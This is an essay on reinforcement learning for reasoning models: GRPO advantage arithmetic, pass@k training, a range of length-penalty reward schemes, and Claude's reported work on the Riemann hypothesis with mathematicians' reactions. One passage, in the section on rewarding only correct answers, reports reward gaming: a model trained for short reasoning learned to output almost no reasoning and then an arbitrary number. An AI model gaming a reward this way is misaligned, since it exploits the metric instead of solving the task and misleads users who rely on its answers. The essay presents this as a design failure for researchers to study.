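Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so Yue and colleagues also compared the solutions themselves. For two AIME problems, they collected 16 solutions from the trained model and 16 from the base model. They then measured each solution's perplexity under the base model, which is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the solution's tokens. The trained model's solutions had perplexity no higher than that of the base model's own more typical solutions. The researchers took this as evidence that the base model was already likely to write such solutions.

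But perplexity is an average over all the tokens, so it can hide a few important choices. Suppose that in a solution of 1,000 tokens, the base model gives 960 a probability of 95% each and the other 40 a probability of 20% each. The perplexity is only 1.12, but the chance of making all 40 unlikely choices is about 1 in 10^28. This doesn't matter if most of these choices only affect wording, but if several of them determine whether the solution works, the base model will rarely find it.

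In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices matter. They ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model and its trained version on 120 AIME problems, comparing each model's most likely token at every step. Where the two agreed, the base model wrote the next token as usual. Where they differed, at about 4% of positions, the trained model supplied the token and the base model continued from there.

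The table compares this mixture with some simpler changes to the base model.

| Who writes the solution | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, using its own top choice where the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, using the trained model's choice where they differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
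| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the improvement from training. Starting the response with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% by itself. One word probably didn't give the model a new mathematical ability, so this part of the gain seems to come from getting the model to use abilities it already had.

The rest is harder to classify. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in the successful mixture, so it clearly had much of the necessary skill. But the other 4% amounts to about 250 choices in an average solution, and simple rules could not replace them. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, yet forcing the base model to write it at set points halved its score. Training seems to have added, among other things, the ability to recognize when to stop and check.

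With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. The trained model's choices may therefore be more useful than its own score with many attempts suggests. Each system gets the same number of attempts, but the mixture runs two models for every token. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result doesn't prove the trained model found solutions the base model could never reach. The base model may sometimes write the borrowed tokens by itself, even though they are not its first choice.

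### Small improvements that multiply

Training that makes each step more reliable can let a model solve problems it almost never solved before. Wang and colleagues consider a problem with five steps, all of which must be right. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time, although it has learned no new kind of step.

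To test this, they invented calculations in four unfamiliar systems, including one based on the rotors of an Enigma machine. They trained models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chained problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those problems. Some of the Llama and Gemma models also got worse at single operations they had mastered.

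Wang and colleagues call this a new capability. Yue and colleagues could reply that the base model already had a small chance of success, and both descriptions fit the same numbers. A model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. An evaluator would probably report that training had created an ability after stopping at 128 attempts, but that it had only reduced the number of attempts needed after continuing to 1,024.

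The difference grows quickly with longer problems. If a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it would need about 29 billion attempts on average to solve it. If training raised the rate to 95% per step, the model would solve the problem in more than a third of its attempts.

### Ability within a budget

A language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, as Wu and colleagues note. So if "can solve" means having any chance of success, every language model can solve every problem whose solution fits within its length limit. Training could then never add an ability, and the claim that RLVR doesn't add any would be true by definition, even for a model with random parameters.

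Yue and colleagues recognise this problem. They accept that picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, and reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. That reply is reasonable, but it makes their argument depend on how many attempts are allowed. They have shown only that RLVR added little to what these models could solve within about a thousand attempts.

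A thief can open a bicycle lock with three dials by trying all 1,000 combinations, and the owner should worry about that. The same method would open a lock with 30 dials, but at one combination a second it would take more than 10^22 years, so nobody would say the thief can open it. Similarly, if a model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts and each attempt costs one cent, a solution costs $10 billion on average. A buyer should treat this model like one that never solves the problem.

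No practical test could distinguish a model that cannot solve a problem from one that solves it very rarely, since 1,000 failed attempts show only that the success rate is probably below 0.3%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero when every attempt fails.

A claim about ability should state how many attempts the system gets and how likely it is to succeed within them. Wu and colleagues define the questions within a model's reach as those it solves with more than a chosen probability per attempt. For example, to have a 95% chance of solving a problem within 100 attempts, a model needs about a 3% chance of success per attempt. No single threshold is correct, but users can often choose one based on their budget and needs.

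Anyone making the claim should also say who checks the answers. With a reliable checker, the base model in the opening example needs about 900 attempts to have a 95% chance of success, and training makes nearly all of those attempts unnecessary. A user without a checker gets little use from the extra attempts, so for them training has turned a problem the model couldn't solve into one it can.

The evidence covers only part of this range. RLVR clearly helps models solve more problems when they get one attempt. When they get hundreds or thousands, it has usually made few new problems solvable and often made a larger number unsolvable, though the curriculum results suggest this can change. The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond its base model.

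## Training rewards that charge for compute

RLVR usually rewards an attempt only for its final answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, point out that a correct answer of 50 tokens gets the same reward as one of 2,000. Developers who want shorter answers have to make the reward depend on length, and some of these rewards have produced models that answer quickly but wrongly.

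### What GRPO gives a rare success

Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each question, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose one attempt in 16 is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about 3.9.

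| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Weight of the whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

The last column comes from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), which proves that a question's total effect on the model is the difference between its average correct and average wrong attempt, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. So although a lone success gets almost four times the push of a success in an evenly split group, its question as a whole counts only about half as much as one with an even split.

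Dividing by the standard deviation favours rare successes. Without this division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, the weights in the last column are squared, and the question with one success counts less than a quarter as much as the evenly split one. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the effect grows with group size. Dropping the division reduces a lone success's advantage to about a third in a group of eight and about a tenth in a group of 100.

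Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 questions, using a single adjustable number to represent the model's ability on each. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter reached 99% with GRPO and 88% without the division. A real language model shares its parameters between questions, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than predict results.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal. Bay and Yearick applied the same calculation to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal because the attempts would be all correct or all incorrect. Some developers discard such groups and sample others, which concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty.

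GRPO may still give rare successes too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers to hard questions, on average, because only groups with mixed results count. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the average success rate among groups of 16 with at least one success is 8.9%, so a correct answer looks more common than it is.

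Length also affects training under the usual form of GRPO, even when the reward doesn't depend on it. GRPO averages each attempt's effect over the attempt's tokens, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as quietly rewarding longer wrong answers.

### Turning search into skill

Rare successes are worth reinforcing because training can make them common. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, so a solution takes about a million tokens. If training on that solution raises the success rate to 50%, solving a similar problem will take about 20,000. A developer who refused to train on the first solution because it used so many tokens would continue to need about a million for each similar problem.

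In expert iteration, a developer runs a search with the current model, trains the model to produce what the search found, and repeats both steps with the improved model. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced the name in a 2017 paper about the board game Hex, in which the search is the expert and the neural network is its apprentice.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in a similar way. At each move, it ran a tree search guided by its network. The search usually chose better moves than the network would have chosen without it, so training adjusted the network to match the search's choices. The next search then started from a better network. The network also learned to judge positions from the results of AlphaZero's games against itself.

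AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, shows how much skill training can transfer from search to a network. DeepMind gave it an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network chose moves without looking ahead. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144 with search. The new network alone was therefore almost as strong as the earlier system with search, although search still added more than 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating.

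Language models can learn from search in the same way if a verifier picks out the good attempts, though few verifiers are as reliable as the rules of a board game.

### Charging every attempt for its length

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, on mathematics problems with several different length charges and kept the other training conditions the same. The simplest charge was a fixed deduction per token:

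reward = correct − 0.3 × tokens / 8,192

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, so a correct answer of 4,096 tokens earns a reward of 0.85. Before training, the model got 88.8% of MATH-500 right with an average of 5,553 tokens. After 400 steps, it used 41% fewer tokens and its accuracy had fallen by two points. After 1,200 steps, it used 90% fewer tokens, but its accuracy had fallen to 68.0%. It solved none of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, compared with nine before training.

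The deduction does most harm when every attempt in a group is wrong. With a plain reward, such a group has no effect on training. With the deduction, wrong answers of 4,000 and 4,100 tokens receive −0.146 and −0.150. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a correct and a wrong answer. Making the deduction smaller doesn't help, because the division cancels out the change. Each problem the model fails to solve therefore trains it to give shorter wrong answers.

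No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.87, so Lee and colleagues are wrong that these advantages can grow without limit as the lengths become similar. Steady pressure over many steps is a better explanation. Lee and colleagues also report that three much smaller penalties on wrong answers led to collapse. But their printed formula for those runs penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which contradicts their explanation, so the run with the fixed deduction is better evidence.

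### Charging only correct answers

A developer can avoid rewarding quick failures by applying the length penalty only to correct answers. Lee and colleagues tried this in two training runs, with a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers. One run ended at 84.4% accuracy with 59% fewer tokens. The other collapsed to 59.6% accuracy, with answers averaging 591 tokens.

A large bonus for short reasoning can ruin training if the model can't yet solve the problems. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning and smaller bonuses for correct answers with longer reasoning. The trained model wrote almost no reasoning, then an arbitrary number, and got 1,270 of 1,319 test questions wrong. Limiting the bonus to correct answers didn't prevent this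 because the model produced so few of them.

Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, adjusts the bonus during training, raising it by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up and cutting it by 5% when accuracy falls by two points or more. It also compares each answer's length with the recent average for correct answers, not with a fixed maximum. The model ended at 88.4% on MATH-500, almost its original accuracy, with 62% fewer tokens. GRPO with no length term cut tokens by 26% without any loss of accuracy, and ACOER used about 48% fewer tokens than that run.

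Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, used a gentler formula to train a coding agent with 4 billion parameters. A successful attempt earns 1 if it uses no more than N tokens. If it uses a larger number, n, it earns

reward = 1 − α ln(n/N)

Suppose N is 8,000 and α is 0.1. A successful attempt of 32,000 tokens is four times the length allowed without penalty, and ln 4 is 1.386, so it earns a reward of about 0.86. Each further doubling in length lowers the reward by another 0.07. The reward would reach zero only at about 176 million tokens, so in practice a long successful attempt always earns more than a failed one, which earns zero at any length. Kim and colleagues did not apply the length penalty to failures because they did not want to punish exploration.

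They also divide by the group's standard deviation, which removes the length penalty when only one attempt succeeds. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 0.86, because lowering the only nonzero reward lowers the standard deviation in the same proportion. If two of the eight succeed, one with 8,000 tokens and the other with 32,000, their advantages are 1.90 and 1.55. A long solution therefore gets full credit if it is the only success in the group, but less if another attempt succeeds with fewer tokens.

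The same division makes the penalty for compute very harsh when every attempt succeeds. If all eight attempts are correct, but four earn 1 and the four slower ones earn 0.86, their advantages are +1 and −1, and training discourages the slower solutions as strongly as wrong answers. Kim and colleagues avoid this by discarding groups where every attempt succeeds.

The charge was added in the third of five training rounds, after attempts had become so long that further training was expensive. It limited the growth in length without noticeably lowering performance. Over all five rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.4% to 61.5%, though most of that gain presumably came from the training tasks rather than the charge.

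### Adjusting the charge to the problem

A thousand extra tokens may be wasteful on simple arithmetic but essential for a hard proof. One solution is to multiply the compute penalty by the share of attempts at the problem that succeed. If the full penalty for an answer is 0.2, it falls to about 0.19 when 15 of 16 attempts succeed and to about 0.01 when only one does.

*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models trained to reason briefly, including Laser-DE, which judges difficulty by success rates within a group. The 1.5-billion-parameter version used 38% fewer tokens than the model it started from, and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 49.5%.

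The higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model reasoned better. Chang and colleagues stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens. Of the original model's unfinished answers on four test sets, 23% already contained the correct result in their reasoning. A model that stops sooner gets credit for such results even if it hasn't learned any mathematics.

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates a question's difficulty by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm" in the model's answer. Its reward penalizes correct answers for both these words and total length, and shifts the balance between the two penalties as the count rises. Training with this reward shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 53.1% and raised its accuracy by 5.8 points. It shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by 35.0% and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. The word count is easier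 to distort than a success rate, because a rambling answer can make an easy question look hard.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Some rewards combine a score for accuracy with one for brevity. Suppose a short wrong answer scores 0 for accuracy and 0.9 for brevity, while a long correct answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0.1 for brevity. Adding the scores gives the wrong answer 0.9, almost as much as the correct answer's 1.1. Multiplying them gives the wrong answer 0 but leaves the correct answer with only 0.1.

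Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, use multiplication and take the median length of a group's correct answers as the budget, b. A correct answer of n tokens earns

reward = min(1, cos(πn/2b) + 0.8) if n is less than b, and 0 otherwise

With a budget of 10,000 tokens, an answer earns the full reward up to about 8,700 tokens. The reward then falls to 0.8 just below the budget and to zero at the budget. A correct answer longer than the median earns no more than a wrong one.

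Taken literally, this formula gives no credit to a lone success. If only one attempt is correct, its own length is the median, so n equals b and the reward is zero. Every attempt in the group then gets zero reward, so the group has no effect on training. Kim and colleagues' reward, by contrast, does not penalize a lone success for its length.

The savings were still large on problems the models could usually solve. Zheng and colleagues tested three Qwen3.5 models on mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. The smallest, with 9 billion parameters, used 46% fewer tokens at the same average accuracy. The 35-billion-parameter model used 42% fewer and lost 0.7 points of accuracy, and the 122-billion-parameter model used 19% fewer and lost 0.1 points. But training took at most 60 steps, while the collapses that Lee and colleagues saw took hundreds of steps. The two studies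 used different models and settings, but the 60-step runs were too short to show whether this reward would stay stable in longer training.

### DeepSeek's price for each effort level

All these methods fix one trade-off between accuracy and length during training. DeepSeek (2026) instead lets users choose. Its model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which went into commercial service in September 2026, receives an effort level from 1 to 100 with each request. During training, the charge per token was lower at higher effort levels:

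deduction = min(C, k(b) × tokens / L)

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here b is the effort level, b_min is the lowest level used in training, L is a reference length, and C is the largest deduction allowed. k₀ sets the overall size of the penalty per token, and τ sets how quickly that penalty falls as effort rises. If b_min and τ were both 25, the penalty per token at effort 100 would be e^−3, or about 5%, of the penalty at effort 25. GRPO compares answers only within the same effort level, so a long answer at effort 100 is never compared with a short one at effort 25.

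Because of the exponential form, equal increases in the effort level lengthen the ideal answer by roughly equal amounts. At the ideal length, one more token raises the chance of solving the problem by exactly as much as the penalty for that token. DeepSeek assumes that this gain shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If it falls by a factor of e every 10,000 tokens and τ is 25, then raising the effort level by 25 lengthens the ideal answer by 10,000 tokens, whatever the starting level.

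Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score rose from 82.4% to 90.6%. The higher setting used about 2.5 times as many tokens, but levels of 60 to 80 achieved most of the gain with less than half the tokens of the maximum. The gains varied widely between benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% on the very hard contest problems of MathArena Apex, but by only 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond.

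DeepSeek's formula applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. Lee and colleagues blamed this feature for collapse, but DeepSeek reports smooth behaviour. The cap may help, since all failures that reach it get the same reward. DeepSeek's model is also several hundred times larger than the one Lee and colleagues used, so their warning may apply mainly to small models.

For teams of agents, DeepSeek penalizes delay instead of total tokens. It measures delay by the longest chain of steps that had to wait for one another, so two agents working side by side for ten minutes count as ten minutes, not twenty. With an eight-hour limit, the best team passed at least 95% of the tests in 30.0% of its attempts on ProgramBench, a software benchmark, compared with 20.4% for the best single agent. The comparison holds time equal but not compute, and extra parallel work adds almost no penalty under this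 reward.

### Charging for some kinds of reasoning

A penalty on total tokens doesn't distinguish useful checks from pointless repetition, so training with it could remove both. The earlier experiment with "Wait" suggests that well-timed checks are valuable.

Chang and colleagues penalize only the tokens a model writes after its first complete answer. On MATH-500, they found that the first complete answer in a small model's reasoning matched its final answer 96% of the time. The model often kept checking anyway, and the text after that first answer made up about 40% of the reasoning in both correct and incorrect responses. Their reward deducts 0.0002 for each of these tokens, so 1,400 of them reduce a correct answer's reward from 1 to 0.72. It deducts nothing for checking intermediate steps before the first complete answer.

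The method shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 53% and raised its average accuracy from 44.7% to 52.0%, again with the 8,192-token limit. But in the same comparison, DLER, a model trained with a simple length limit, reached 54.9% with 52% fewer tokens. Careful training with a crude penalty can therefore work better than a precise penalty. Late checking may also have caught a real mistake in the 4% of cases where the answer changed.

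*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, November 2026) adjusts an existing length penalty according to what each stretch of reasoning does. A small classifier labels whether a stretch works out the problem's constraints, carries out a calculation or changes the approach, and a stretch can have several labels. The method reduces the penalty by 10% for stretches that only work out constraints and by 5% for those that also calculate. It increases the penalty by 10% for stretches that contain an exact repetition. The penalty applies only to correct answers.

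On 1,379 questions in mathematics and science, this shortened answers by a further 3.1% and left single-attempt accuracy at about 62.1%. The share of questions the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 86.1% to 87.7%. Only increasing the penalty for repetition achieved almost none of this, so reducing the penalty for working out constraints seems to matter. The gain is small, but it suggests that some of the reasoning that ordinary length penalties remove helps a model find rarer solutions.

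The table gives the changes each method produced. The rows used different models and tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Charge | Model size (billions of parameters) | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deduction from every attempt | 1.7 | −20.8 | 90% |
| Bonus for short correct answers, two runs | 1.7 | −4.4 and −29.2 | 59% and 89% |
| Adaptive bonus (ACOER) | 1.7 | −0.4 | 62% |
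| Scaled by success rate (Laser-DE) | 1.5 and 7 | +4.8 and +8.0 | 38% and 44% |
| Scaled by signs of reflection | 1.5 and 7 | +5.8 and +2.7 | 53% and 35% |
| Accuracy multiplied by brevity (HMPO) | 9, 35 and 122 | 0.0, −0.7 and −0.1 | 46%, 42% and 19% |
| Late checking only (APR) | 1.5 and 7 | +7.3 and +6.4 | 53% and 57% |
| By function, compared with an existing charge | 1.5 | 0.0 | 3% |

### Losses on hard problems

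Averages can hide losses on the problems that need long reasoning. ACOER kept almost all of its model's accuracy on MATH-500 overall, but accuracy on the hardest of the five difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Zheng and colleagues also tested ThinkPrune, which trains models under progressively tighter token limits. It cut token use by 64% to 72% and lowered AIME scores by 11 to 22 points.

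Penalising compute hurts performance on hard problems partly because the few successful attempts tend to be long. A penalty on all attempts makes the model less likely to retry a promising but lengthy method that failed. If the method succeeds, a penalty on correct answers favours any shorter solution in the same group of attempts. Both effects can narrow the range of methods the model tries.

### Rewarding a group if any attempt succeeds

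*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) takes the opposite approach by using pass@k as the training goal. It divides the attempts at a question into sets of k and rewards a set if any attempt in it is correct. It then calculates advantages by comparing the sets and gives every attempt its set's advantage.

Suppose that one of 16 attempts succeeds and k is 4, so the attempts are randomly divided into four sets of 4. The set containing the success earns 1 and the other three earn 0, which gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. The three failed attempts in the winning set get the same credit as the success, partly by luck. Over many random divisions, the failures average an advantage of −0.12, compared with −0.26 under ordinary GRPO. Training therefore pushes the model less strongly away from approaches that failed this time.

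The method gives little weight to problems the model already solves fairly often. If eight of the 16 attempts succeed, all four sets have about an 85% chance of containing a success, and the problem then has no effect on training. Ordinary GRPO would give that problem the most weight.

Raising a problem's success rate, p, by a small amount raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 8, this factor is about 7.5 when the model succeeds 1% of the time, but only 0.06 when it succeeds half the time. Training for pass@8 therefore strongly rewards a model for starting to solve hard problems but barely rewards it for becoming more reliable on problems it already solves half the time.

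Pass@k training suits a developer whose users can run many attempts and check them all, as with a proof checker. It can also help early in training, when a model might otherwise settle on one method too soon. The developer could then switch to ordinary rewards to make the new solutions reliable. A user who asks once and can't check the answer benefits far more from raising a success rate from 50% to 95% than from raising another from 1% to 5%, but pass@k training rewards the second improvement more. It also can't help with a problem that the model never solves, because every set of attempts then earns zero reward.

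## Credit for mathematical discoveries made by large searches

Counting every token against a model makes sense if it will answer millions of similar questions. An open problem in mathematics needs only one proof, which anyone can then check and use for free, so even a very expensive search may be worth paying for. A proof checker also removes most of the kind of doubt that remains when a program has passed only weak tests.

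### Two ideas from sixty agents

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and the inputs where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians could not prove the full conjecture, but they proved it for a growing share of the zeros, which had reached 41.6% by the summer of 2026.

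Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised the share to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the full hypothesis. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, one copy of Claude launched and coordinated about 60 others over a day and a half. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $2,300 at Claude Opus 4.1's price of $75 per million, not counting the text Claude read.

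Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs without human editing, groups the subagents by the purpose each turned out to serve.

| Role | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Supplied the core ideas | 2 |
| Tried to make progress on the hypothesis, without success | 30 |
| Produced background or extra material for the paper | 6 |
| Produced other results and tools | 7 |
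| Checked arguments | 13 |
| Wrote the paper or reviewed the literature | 2 |

The 60 attempts were not independent, because some failures helped later attempts. One subagent failed to construct an object that would have proved the hypothesis, but found that a related matrix, computed from prime numbers, had many negative eigenvalues (an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular direction). Twelve hours later, the coordinator suggested that a subagent called E2 count negative eigenvalues to limit the number of zeros off the line. E2 found that the correct version of the matrix had no negative eigenvalues in any range it tested, so counting them was no help, and it counted the positive ones instead.

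The counting argument is short. Suppose that a region contains N zeros, none of them repeated. Let a be the number on the line. The rest come in mirror-image pairs, so if there are b pairs, N = a + 2b. Each zero on the line contributes at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each pair. The number of positive eigenvalues, p, is therefore at most a + b, which gives

a ≥ 2p − N

E2 used the primes to show that p is at least about three-quarters of N, so at least half the zeros are on the line. According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), this took E2 three and a half hours and 53 tool calls.

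The coordinator expected the claim to be wrong and sent it to three subagents to find the error. They found one repairable gap. Sumner then asked for two-thirds, and another subagent found a strong enough inequality with a five-line proof. A refinement brought the figure to 67.2%. Claude later produced a version that a computer could check, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the argument.

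The 650 ideas from the first session contributed nothing to the proof. The coordinator used the session's records only as a list of things not to repeat. The compute used on those ideas still belongs in the total for the discovery, because nobody knew beforehand which session would succeed.

The paper names Claude (2026) as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. It credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. The proof depends on published theorems, including recent work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, so other people had already done some of the search.

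### Seventeen million lines of code

James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that he saw no way to get from the August result to the full Riemann hypothesis. A proof later came by a different route. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a more general version of it. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

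A small program called the kernel checks each logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel has several versions in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it, so people must also check that this is the statement they care about. The organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, a group concerned with Lean's mathematical library, had checked both the proof and the statement by the next day and expressed full confidence in the proof.

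The length of Claude's code is poor evidence of how much searching took place. A one-page proof can come after a million failed attempts, and writing out every step of a familiar argument can make it enormous. Anthropic also had Claude translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. This took 13 million lines and about six billion output tokens, nearly 200 times as many as the August discovery, even though the agents closely followed Andrew Wiles's original argument.

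Much of the Riemann code was also unnecessary. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge called it "full of garbage obviously, but compiles" and wrote that his claim of a 250,000-page written version had been a joke. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The compact version is less than half of one percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked it and found no errors.

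Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic seems to have published how much compute the proof took or how many approaches failed. But Alpöge has described the ideas behind it in a letter that Mowshowitz quotes at length. He had been working on a simplified problem in which two quite different ideas fitted together, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem.

Alpöge and Claude modeled their approach on an argument by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. For example, (x − 2)³ has a triple zero at x = 2. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude looked at chains of operations called theta lifts that could imitate multiplicity. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of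 length √X, which would be 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

Rubinstein has since set out the core of the proof in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements conflict, just as a whole number divisible by 1,000 cannot lie between 1 and 999. Claude may have tried many things that failed, but blind search does not produce an argument with this structure.

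Alpöge also contributed substantially by choosing the approach, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report in which the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The proof is therefore good evidence of what Claude can do with expert guidance, but weaker evidence of what it could have done alone.

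### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

As a result, the proof deserves full credit whatever it cost. The hypothesis would be no less true if Claude had failed a billion times first, and mathematicians who had proved other theorems by assuming it can now drop the assumption. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and its main conditions are publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. None of these depends on the amount of computation. The institute has not decided whether to award the prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, notes that the rules date from before modern AI, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

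Several mathematicians object that they want more than a correct answer. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects some of their comments to the press. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told *Quanta* that mathematics is really about "why?", which this proof does not answer at all. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told *Nature* that the release was "garbled" and that Alpöge should have written an intelligible account before announcing the result. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge had admitted this lack of understanding in a footnote, warning that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

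One argument for understanding mathematics is practical. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. On this view, a company cannot treat mathematics as a question-answering service, because it would often ask the wrong questions.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI. In his October talk *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) called problem solving a proxy for more valuable goals. The proxy worked while proofs were scarce because someone who proved a famous conjecture had almost always learned something others could use. If nobody has read the proof, there is no longer any guarantee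 that someone has learned something from it.

I find this persuasive as a reason to withhold some credit for a proof that explains little, but not as a reason to discount a proof because it took many attempts. If Claude had written the same 17 million lines on its first try, the proof would explain no more than it does now. The August argument came after hundreds of failures, but its main counting step takes a few lines.

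The mathematician Eugenia Cheng comes closer to objecting to the method. She compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering. The comparison works if the value of mathematics lies in the work of reaching a result, but it works less well for someone who needs to know whether the hypothesis is true and doesn't mind how it is proved.

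Some mathematicians also object to how companies choose what to search for. In September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists signed a declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), saying that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms both mathematics and the people who work in it. In *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, Bumiller reports Tao's concern that young mathematicians may lose years of work when a company solves their problem first.

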